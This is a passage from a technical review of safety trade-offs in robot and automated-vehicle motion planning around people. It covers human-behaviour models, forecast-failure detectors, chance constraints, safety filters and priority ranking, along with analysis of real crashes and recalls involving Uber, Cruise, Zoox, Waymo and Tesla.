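Some people do not notice a robot, or notice it and expect it to get out of the way. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, allow for them in two ways. First, the human model mixes deliberate and random behaviour:

P(u) = (1 − ω) · P_deliberate(u) + ω · P_random(u)

P_deliberate puts all its probability on the action that would suit the person best, P_random gives every action the same probability, and ω sets the balance between them. With the paper's settings of ω = 0.5 and 25 possible actions, the best action has a probability of 0.52 and each of the others 0.02.

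A planner with this model never treats an available action as impossible, but this gives only limited protection. The paper's planner avoids only places where the predicted collision probability is at least 5%, so it can ignore a place that the person would reach through just one of the random actions.

The other part is a switch in the person's assumed objective. In the model, a concerned person minimises distance to their goal, effort, and closeness to the robot, while an unconcerned person minimises only the first two. The planner learns which kind of person it faces from their actions. Suppose a concerned person would step aside, an unconcerned one would carry straight on, and the planner considers both types equally likely. If the person carries straight on, the odds become 0.52 to 0.02, so the probability that they are unconcerned rises from 50% to 96%. But the planner learns this only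 once the robot is close enough for a concerned person to behave differently from an unconcerned one.

In an experiment with a small wheeled robot and a walking person, the planner distinguished the two kinds of behaviour. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh report that the robot deviated 62% more from its best path around the unconcerned person. Their measure adds up the squared distance to the goal over time, so the path was not necessarily 62% longer. The planner was cautious with one person and efficient with another, which is impossible with fixed caution. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh report no collision rates, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often the planner would avoid a collision. The robot moved at about a tenth of a metre per second and looked only two steps ahead, and they name the amount of computation required as the main obstacle to wider use.

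### Detecting a predictor that is out of its depth

Modern driving systems often use large neural networks, which have no β to adjust. These networks do output an uncertainty estimate, but it can be wrong in the same situations as the forecast. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, call such failures silent because the predicted paths still look plausible and the estimated uncertainty does not rise, although accuracy has collapsed. A planner that relies on this estimate would not become more cautious, so recent work adds a separate detector.

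Guo and Su monitor the network's errors as people's actual movements become known. The difficulty is that errors vary a great deal even in familiar traffic. They alternate between a low level in routine flow and a high level in complicated interactions, so one large error does not mean that the network has failed. The detector learns the normal pattern of alternation from the training data. It then divides new errors into blocks and updates a running total after each one:

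W_new = max(0, W_old + D − ζ)

D measures how far the pattern in the latest block differs from the normal one, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when the running total W exceeds a threshold b. Suppose ζ is 0.3 and b is 1. Normal blocks with D = 0.2 leave W at zero. If the traffic changes and D rises to 0.7, each block adds 0.4 to W, and the alarm comes after three blocks. Doubling the threshold reduces false alarms but delays this alarm to the sixth block.

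A planner must also wait four seconds before it can fully score a four-second forecast. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid this delay by testing the network on movement that has already happened. An added component predicts the second half of a vehicle's recorded track from the first half. The detector then calculates how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the actual second half, and treats a large change as a sign of unfamiliar traffic.

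On a dataset with unfamiliar cities and weather, this score ranked an unfamiliar scene above a familiar one 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. Using the size of the prediction error on the past track as the score gave 51%. In a highway simulator, the method also gave better warning of collisions one second ahead than similar detectors. Still, 71% is a weak basis for deciding when to brake, and an unfamiliar city does not always mean a wrong forecast. On a familiar road, a driver may not look unusual until they fail to yield.

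Guo and Su's detector scored higher on the same kind of measure: 93% on highway data, 89% in mixed urban traffic and 84% in unstructured urban traffic. The figures are not directly comparable because the datasets differ and their detector uses the actual errors. When they set it to catch 95% of real changes, it raised false alarms in 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in unstructured urban traffic.

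Those rates raise the problem of permanent caution again. Suppose the network can't forecast reliably in one of every 1,000 highway cases. At the 95% setting, the detector would raise about 240 false alarms for each real one, and a car that slowed down for every alarm would do so in about a quarter of ordinary driving. Raising the threshold would prevent most of these slowdowns, but the car would then rely on bad forecasts for longer before it reacted.

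## Is safety better imposed as a constraint than as a weighted term?

A planner with a weighted safety term accepts any risk if the gain in task utility is large enough. In the merging scene, merging ahead carries a collision probability of 0.02, so a safety weight of 1,000 gives it a penalty of 20 units. A delivery deadline that made merging ahead worth 30 units more than waiting would outweigh that penalty, and the planner would merge. A constraint that limits the collision probability to 0.01 rules out merging ahead, whatever the deadline is worth. In *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control*, Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues (2020) hold that an automated car must always choose the safest sensible path, even if it uses more energy or takes longer.

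But a planner uses predictions to evaluate a constraint, just as it does for a weighted term. If the human model predicts a collision probability of 0.001 for that merge, the merge is within the limit of 0.01. The protection a constraint gives therefore depends on what its designer assumes about people.

### A limit on the predicted collision probability

A *chance constraint* excludes every plan whose predicted collision probability exceeds a limit ε:

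P(collision | plan) ≤ ε

A designer could instead require the plan to be safe for every human action with nonzero probability. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* argues that this is too conservative, because one very unlikely decision by a driver can rule out an otherwise good plan. The designer must also decide whether the limit applies to each time step or to the whole plan, because small risks at each step can add up, as they could for Fisac and colleagues' drone.

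A chance constraint assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events predicted with a probability of 5% happen 5% of the time. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested what happens when they are not. Their simulated robot travelled 36 metres along a corridor while pedestrians walked past it and across its path. The planner combined a weighted risk penalty with a limit on collision probability. Serfling and colleagues deliberately made its uncertainty about the pedestrians, and about the robot's own position, too small or too large. They counted a collision at every time step in which the robot's centre was within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian's. In the densest crowd, they found:

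| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Runs that reached the goal | Travel time | Predicted collision rate | Actual collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.82% |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.31% |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.06% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.83% |

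When the planner was overconfident about the pedestrians, the actual collision rate was more than 50 times the predicted rate. Exaggerating only the uncertainty about the pedestrians gave the highest success rate, but the robot took about ten seconds longer. Exaggerating both uncertainties made the robot faster again but less successful, although a designer would add caution to make it more successful.

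Serfling and colleagues attribute this to *probability dilution*, in which a forecast spreads probability over such a wide area that little of it falls near any one spot. Low confidence can have the same effect in Fisac and colleagues' planner. Suppose a robot plans to drive straight through the spot where a person is most likely to be standing. If the person's predicted position has a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, the probability that they are within 0.8 metres of that spot is 27%. With a standard deviation of 3 metres, it is 3.5%, so the plan meets a limit of 5%.

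Poorer localisation, rather than dilution, could account for some of the failures, because the setting that exaggerated the robot's uncertainty about its own position also affects how it estimates that position. The paper is also inconsistent about the limit. One formula implies a maximum of 5% per step, while another would reject only plans above 95%. If the second is correct, safety depended almost entirely on the weighted penalty.

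### Planning for a range of forecasts

A designer who doubts the forecast can require the plan to be safe under similar forecasts too. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, do this for a machine and a human approaching the same crossing. The human either brakes or carries on, with probabilities that depend on how soon each of them will arrive. A program estimates these probabilities from recorded decisions, and the planner then considers every distribution p close to the estimate p̂:

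D(p ‖ p̂) ≤ η

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a choice between two actions it is

D = p · ln(p / p̂) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − p̂))

where p and p̂ are now the true and estimated probabilities of one of the actions. The planner must keep the collision probability below its limit under the worst distribution in the set. It also minimises its expected cost under the worst distribution.

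Suppose the learned model gives a driver in the merging scene a 0.1 probability of holding speed, and half of those cases lead to a collision, so the predicted collision probability is 0.05. With η = 0.044, the set includes every probability of holding speed up to about 0.2, so the planner must allow for a collision probability of 0.1.

The size of the set depends on the amount of data. Börve and colleagues take a bound from learning theory,

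r = (B · R / √n) · (2 + √(2 · ln(2/α)))

and set η = √r. Here n is the number of recorded decisions, α is the probability that the bound fails, and B and R limit the size of the model's inputs and parameters. With more data, the set shrinks towards the learned forecast.

They compared this planner with a robust one, which avoids both human actions whatever their probabilities, and with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities. Each planner made a single six-second plan with branches for the human's possible decisions. The limit on the probability of breaking a 3-metre safety distance was 10%.

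| Planner | Recorded decisions | Expected cost | Machine crosses first | Breaks the safety distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | None | 188.55 | 1.71% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.00% | About 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.31% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.90% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true probabilities | – | 18.85 | 58.76% | 2.92% |

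Even a thousand recorded decisions recovered most of the performance lost to full robustness, with almost no violations. But the formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With the paper's constants, the guaranteed probability that the set contains the true distribution is at most 69% for a million decisions and about 94% for a billion. Börve and colleagues suspect their bounds are too loose.

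The method protects against wrong probabilities for the actions on its list, but not against actions missing from it. It assumes that the designer knows how a human brakes and how a human carries on. A driver who starts to brake and then accelerates is outside every distribution in the set. The simulated human also chose actions using a formula that the learning program could represent exactly.

### Filters that correct the planner's actions

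A safety filter leaves the planner's score alone and checks each action before the machine carries it out, as the supervisor in Mo and colleagues' highway planner does. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a filter for a robot moving near a person. It calculates a *safety index*:

φ = d_min² + ρ − d² − k · ḋ

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, ḋ is the rate at which that distance changes (negative when they approach each other), d_min is the smallest allowed distance, k is a positive constant and ρ is a safety margin. While φ is negative, the filter leaves the robot's command unchanged. Once φ reaches zero, the filter permits only commands that reduce φ at a rate of at least η_R, and picks the one closest to the robot's original command.

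The margin grows with uncertainty about the person:

ρ = 3 · √(s · Σ · sᵀ) + (η_R + λ₀) · t_s

Σ describes how widely the person's next position and velocity may vary around the prediction, and s is the sensitivity of φ to that variation. The square root is therefore the standard deviation of φ due to the person's movement over one time step of length t_s. The term λ₀ is a hand-set allowance for other uncertainties.

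Suppose the robot is 2 metres from a person, with d_min = 1 and k = 2. If the margin is 0.5, the filter steps in when the two approach each other at 1.25 metres per second. If greater uncertainty raises the margin to 1.5, it steps in at 0.75 metres per second.

Pandya and Liu show that the filter keeps the robot in the safe set with a probability of at least 99.7%, provided that the prediction errors are normally distributed and Σ matches their real statistics. If the errors' standard deviation is really twice what Σ implies, the margin covers one and a half standard deviations instead of three. The requirement on φ then fails in 6.7% of the steps where it applies, instead of 0.13%. The filter has no safety weight, but like a weighted planner, it can fail because its model of the person is wrong.

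Filtering can also limit what the robot learns about the person. In tests with a simulated person, Pandya and Liu gave the robot a wrong model of how the person reacts to it and let it correct the model as it moved. The filter intervened 19.7 times per 100 steps when the robot sought out unfamiliar situations, 6.3 times when it simply headed for its goal, and 0.9 times when it kept to situations it could predict. The exploring robot learned the best model, but the filter made that model worse when the person reacted only at close range, because it kept the robot too far away to see those reactions. When the person reacted from further away, the filter made no significant difference.

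### Games against a worst-case person

The most cautious design treats the person as an opponent. In a *reach-avoid game*, the robot tries to reach a target without entering a failure state, such as a collision, and the person tries to prevent this. Let l(x) be zero or less when state x is in the target, and g(x) be positive when x is a failure. The value of a state is

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min_{u_R} max_{u_H} V(x⁺) } }

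where u_R is the robot's action, u_H is the person's and x⁺ is the state that follows. The innermost part says that the robot picks the action with the lowest resulting value, assuming that the person will respond with whatever raises it most. The surrounding minimum gives a state a value of zero or less if the robot is already at the target or can still get there. The outer maximum makes the value positive if the state is a failure, even if the target is within reach. If V(x) ≤ 0, the robot can reach the target safely whatever the person does.

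This needs only the physical limits on how the person can move, not a forecast. Those limits are so wide that a driver in the next lane could accelerate into any gap or swerve at the merging car, which brings back the freezing robot problem.

In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) keep the opponent but restrict what it can do. Their method, SLIDE, uses a conditional prediction network, which gives several possible responses to each robot plan and a probability for each. SLIDE drops the responses whose probability is below a threshold, then drops the unlikely actions within each remaining response. The opponent may take any action between the smallest and largest that remain. On average, this cut the opponent's range in each control dimension from 20 units to about 8, while marginal predictions cut it only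 to between 12 and 13.

The state in the game also includes the forecast, which lets the robot plan for how its uncertainty will change as it watches the person. This gives the game 39 dimensions, too many to solve exactly, so Pandya and colleagues trained neural networks to play both sides. The result has no formal guarantee, and they leave checking the learned value function to future work.

They tested the method on two simulated arms, one for the robot and one for the human, reaching for objects on a table that held two mugs and two bottles. The simulated human tried to take a different type of object from the robot, so the robot could influence the human's choice by reaching first. Over 1,000 trials with a 15-second limit, the results were:

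| Controller | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple filter with a safety index | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Game, fully worst-case human | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game, limits from marginal predictions | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Game, limits from conditional predictions (SLIDE) | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was clearly faster than the fully worst-case controller. The difference in collisions, 19 against 14, is small enough to be chance. It would matter on a production line if it were real, but 1,000 trials are too few to tell whether it is.

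The simple filter did badly because Pandya and colleagues tuned its index by hand without fully accounting for the limits on the robot's motors, so it sometimes required movements the arm could not make. They expect a properly designed index to bring the filter's performance close to the worst-case controller's, so the result counts against hand-tuned filters rather than filters in general.

Pandya and colleagues then tested two kinds of human absent from the network's training data. A stubborn human, who never changed objects, barely affected the collision rate, which was 1.8%. The forecasts usually still included the possibility that this human would carry on, so the opponent could use it. An adversarial human, who went for the robot's apparent target, doubled collisions to 3.8% by taking actions that the forecasts left out as too unlikely. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the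 fully worst-case controller when predictions turn out badly, but this would bring back the delay in noticing bad predictions that limits confidence-aware prediction. They did not report how the worst-case controller performed against these two humans.

### What constraints cost

Constraints can leave a planner without any acceptable plan, as happened with Morton and colleagues' cornered robot. Brüdigam and colleagues describe how this happens with chance constraints. If a cyclist does something improbable, the car may have no command that keeps the collision probability below the limit. It then needs a separate emergency rule, such as full braking, which may not be the safest response.

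Designers often avoid this by letting the planner relax the constraint. *HMPCC* (2025) describes robots that limit the probability of coming within a safety distance of a person. It adds a variable at each step of the horizon that loosens this limit, to account for the growing uncertainty about where the person will be. The constraint can therefore be loosest where the person's position is most uncertain. The designer also has to penalise the loosening and choose a weight for that penalty, as with an exact penalty.

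Someone must also choose the limit. Fisac and colleagues used 1% for their drone, and Börve and colleagues used 10% for the crossing. Brüdigam and colleagues call the choice challenging because a high limit increases risk and a low one reduces efficiency. Choosing a safety weight involves the same trade-off.

A chance constraint does not penalise risk below its limit. Suppose one plan is worth 7.6 units with a collision probability of 0.009, and another is worth 7.5 with no risk. Under a limit of 0.01 the planner picks the first, although any safety weight above about 11 would make it pick the second. A constraint therefore works better when combined with a weighted term that penalises risk below the limit than it does alone.

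Filters have a different drawback, which is that they refuse safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Their experiment involved no people. A planner pushed a ball towards a goal in a simulated maze that contained a block. Each filter worked from a compressed summary of the camera images and the ball's motion. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold using unsafe actions held back from training, so that a new unsafe action would have at most a 2% chance of passing.

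| Summary used by the filter | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted where the block was the hazard | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% |
| The planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The planner's, retrained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

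(In the runs that counted goals, the last filter used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

The first two summaries left out nearly all information about the block. A push towards the block and a push into empty space looked the same to the filter, so it could refuse the dangerous one only by refusing both. Mootz and colleagues prove that, when information is missing in this way, filters that give similar situations the same answer cannot reduce their refusals below a certain level. A filter monitoring a driver would have the same problem if its sensors could not detect whether the driver was paying attention.

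All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but the first accepted 15% of the unsafe actions that involved the block, so a filter can meet a guarantee about the average hazard and still fail often on one kind. The trade-off between safety and utility also remained. When Mootz and colleagues tightened the best filter to accept 0.2% of unsafe actions instead of 2%, it refused 28% of safe actions instead of 16%. The guarantee also applies only to random actions like those in the recorded data, so it doesn't cover a planner's actions, which are not random.

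### Putting objectives in order of priority

Between a weight and a constraint there is a third possibility, which is to rank the objectives. The planner first finds the plans that do best on the most important objective, then uses the second objective to choose among those, and so on. Mathematicians call this lexicographic optimisation, because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then the next. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) gives the general procedure. For each objective j in turn, solve

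minimise q_j(w) subject to q_i(w) ≤ q_i\* for every i < j

where w is the plan, q_j(w) is its cost on objective j, and q_i\* is the lowest cost the planner found for the more important objective i. No gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one, as with a constraint. But if every plan carries some danger, the planner still returns the least dangerous.

Brüdigam and colleagues apply this to collision probability. Their planner first finds the commands that minimise the probability of coming too close, then picks the one among them that best serves speed and energy use. It minimises that probability only for the next time step, because doing so over several steps would make it nearly as conservative as a planner that prepares for the worst case. Their practical version assumes that people deviate from the prediction equally in all directions, with small deviations more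 likely than large ones. This assumption poorly describes a driver who will either brake or hold speed.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank avoiding collisions above making progress, and progress above staying in lane. A strict ranking, they point out, is too sensitive to tiny differences. With costs of 3.005 and 100 on two objectives, a plan beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2, because the first objective decides the matter by a thousandth. They therefore sort each cost into a few levels and treat costs at the same level as equal. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane:

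| Path | Collision level (0–1) | Progress level (0–6) | Lane level (0–3) | 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Stays in the lane behind it | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The last column shows that a weighted sum can reproduce the ranking once the costs are divided into levels. The worst progress and lane levels add up to 27, so they can never outweigh a collision at 32. Halder and colleagues use this kind of conversion so that an ordinary optimiser can solve the problem. The designer then has to choose the boundaries between levels instead of tuning the weights.

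Those boundaries matter a great deal for collision risk. In the merging scene, a planner that minimised collision probability before anything else would always wait, since waiting carries no risk. If it treated every probability up to 0.01 as equal, it would choose the gradual merge, as would a planner with a chance constraint at that limit.

Some planners combine all these methods. *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026) describes one that enforces a minimum gap as a constraint. It then minimises, in order, any shortfall from a larger safety margin, lane violations, discomfort and energy use, where it weights battery energy against fuel. The planner can therefore give up part of the larger margin when space is tight while keeping the minimum gap.

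Ranking safety first does not protect against a wrong human model and can increase the damage. Suppose staying in lane is worth 6 units and has a correctly predicted collision probability of 0.002. A sharp move into the next lane is worth 2 units, and the model predicts a collision probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.02. A weighted planner stays in lane at any safety weight below 4,000. A planner that ranks collision probability first, without levels, makes the sharp move, which is ten times as likely to cause a collision as staying in lane.

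## Have such failures happened on public roads?

In several crashes on public roads, an automated car acted on a wrong prediction of what another road user would do. Company filings and official investigations often describe the mistaken prediction in detail, but they almost never give the planner's score, so nobody outside the company can tell how much risk the planner allowed.

### A bus that did not yield

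On 14 February 2016, a Google test car was driving in a wide lane in Mountain View, California, when it came to sandbags around a storm drain. To get past them, it began moving back towards the centre of the lane, where a city bus was approaching. About three seconds later, the car hit the side of the bus, according to CarAdvice's *Google self-driving car has “some responsibility” in bus accident*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google at fault for its self-driving car crash?* reports that the car was travelling at less than 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and that nobody was hurt.

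The car's test driver had expected the bus to slow down or stop and let the car in, and Google said its software had predicted the same. In those three seconds the bus covered about 20 metres, while the car was moving slowly enough to stop almost at once. A planner that replans several times a second should have had many chances to detect that the bus wasn't yielding. The published accounts don't explain why the car kept going. The human model may have kept predicting that the bus would brake late, or the planner may have accounted for the risk and proceeded anyway.

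Google admitted "some responsibility" for its self-driving car hitting a bus and changed its software to avoid similar crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016). The accounts mention no trade-off between safety and progress.

### The death in Tempe

The best-documented case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software predicted as the car approached at about 44 mph:

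| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
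| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and its presumed goal. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk. Yet Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so the software's model of people left out common behaviour.

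At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, even within the software's braking limits. But the software predicted no conflict until she was already partly in the car's lane. The NTSB describes the software's braking rules, not a scoring formula, but if the planner did use a weighted safety term, the weight would have multiplied a predicted danger of about zero.

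The braking rules explicitly traded a faster response in emergencies for fewer unnecessary manoeuvres. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the test driver took over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

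The test driver was looking down until about a second before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from NTSB's figures shows how the trade-off affected the crash. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away at 43 mph, with 1.2 seconds until impact. With deceleration rising at 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Braking immediately within the limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have been about 23 mph. The delay and the gentle braking therefore made the crash worse, but the bad predictions had already left the car too little time to stop.

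Uber removed the delay and let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The new software also kept a record of an object's movement after reclassifying it, and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

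Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the change would have caused at 45 mph. NTSB's account also gives no figure for the false alarms the delay had prevented, which is needed to judge whether the original trade-off was reasonable.

### Recalls over wrong predictions

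In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a fleet of robotaxis, the recall is usually a software update.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the sequence. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, which at first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear section with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus. The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* gives the speed as 10 mph.

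The faulty software had been in use since 12 January. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash and concluded that the same error would not recur. It did not explain what the update changed or record any trade-off.

An earlier Cruise crash does involve a recorded choice between risks. On 3 June 2022, a driverless car was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car near the back.

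Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that the software had to choose between two risks and "chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision". That implies some comparison of how severe the possible crashes would be. But Cruise did not publish the severities or the probabilities, so readers cannot check whether stopping was the better choice, even by the software's own forecast.

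The crash doesn't show that the human model was generally poor. A driver in a right-turn lane usually turns right, and the police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. It disabled these turns across its fleet, then gradually restored them after a software update that improved predictions.

In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox made the opposite mistake to Google's car. It expected a car approaching from the side to keep going, so it slowed and steered right. The other car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided (Claims Journal, 2025). Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* attributes the crash risk to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph. The wording suggests the weakness that confidence-aware planners try to address,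 but the published description does not give the prediction's confidence level.

One recall mentions a number that resembles part of a planner's score. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reports that in 2024 a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed, and that Waymo later recalled its fleet of 672 vehicles. No people were involved in the crash. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists several conditions for such a crash, one of which is that the perception system had given the pole "a low damage score". The score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which would make it part of the predicted danger rather than the safety weight. Waymo did not publish the score's value or explain how the planner used it.

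### More assertive driving at Waymo

The crashes above resulted from mistakes, but companies have also deliberately changed how assertively their cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

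Ludwick's example was a delivery truck blocking a lane. The rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round the truck, as a human driver would. This changes how the software ranks one traffic rule against another, but it might not change the weight the software gives to danger to people. Other reports are harder to explain by a change in how rules are ranked. A passenger told Bindley that the cars pass closer to other vehicles than a human driver would, and a pedestrian described a Waymo that accelerated as soon as he had cleared its front end. Waymo could have produced such behaviour by lowering a safety weight, by rewarding progress more, or by adopting a human model that predicts people will stay out of the way.

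Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections. These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, but judging the change in Waymo's driving style requires comparing the old style with the new one.

Combining both styles in one total could hide a large difference between them. Suppose the cautious style had 9 serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had, and the assertive style doubled this to 18. If a tenth of the miles were driven in the assertive style, the combined figure would be 9.9, and the overall reduction would fall only from 91% to 90%. Detecting a doubling by the statistical standards used earlier for collision counts would require driving the same distance in each style, far enough to expect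 about 24 serious crashes in the cautious style and 47 in the assertive one.

Assertive cars might instead have fewer crashes, if hesitant ones confuse other drivers. A before-and-after comparison would not settle this by itself, because Waymo has also changed other parts of its software and where it operates.

Waymo has also planned a voluntary recall over its cars' behaviour near school buses, according to EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style confirmed by Alphabet unit*. The recall came at around the same time as the shift to assertive driving, but the timing is not evidence that the new style caused the problem.

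### Tesla's selectable styles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver has to supervise it. Customers can choose its speed profile. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which its release note described as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing profile Hurry. The note, reproduced in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, does not mention risk. Tesla might not have changed how the software treats danger. But if the software uses a weighted score and the profile puts more weight on speed, danger counts for less relative to speed, as it did in the experiment by Mo and colleagues, where the safety weight stayed fixed.

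Claims Journal (2025) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla within days for information about the new Mad Max profile, while stressing that the human driver remains fully responsible. The agency had already opened a broader investigation on 7 October. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million vehicles and violations such as driving through red lights. The reports that prompted this investigation predate Mad Max, so they cannot be evidence about it.

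By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for 33 details of each incident, including the software version, the map version and the car's speed when the first alert sounded, but not the selected speed profile. The vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested might contain the profile. Investigators cannot compare the profiles' crash rates without knowing which profile was selected in each incident and how many miles were driven in each.

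Even those rates would need careful interpretation, because drivers who choose Mad Max may differ from those who choose a gentler profile in where they drive and how closely they supervise the car. NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to answer its question about software changes.

Tesla's driverless cars are also under scrutiny. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition claiming that they speed through active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency estimates the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and has counted four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. Four incidents could reveal a fault in how the cars recognise school zones, but they are weak evidence about the risk of driving more assertively.

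Tesla's own safety statistics do not provide the missing evidence. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cites a Reuters investigation and calls those statistics misleading and incomplete. The letter also criticises gaps in the agency's data collection. The public evidence therefore cannot isolate the effect of a change in assertiveness for either company.

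### What it would take to judge a safety weight

Crash records reveal little about the safety weight, partly because planners with very different weights can take the same action. As in the earlier merge example, a planner may cut in because its weight is low or because its human model underestimates the risk. In the first case, the planner predicted the danger but the low weight let it proceed, so the designer should consider raising the weight. In the second, the human model needs correcting.

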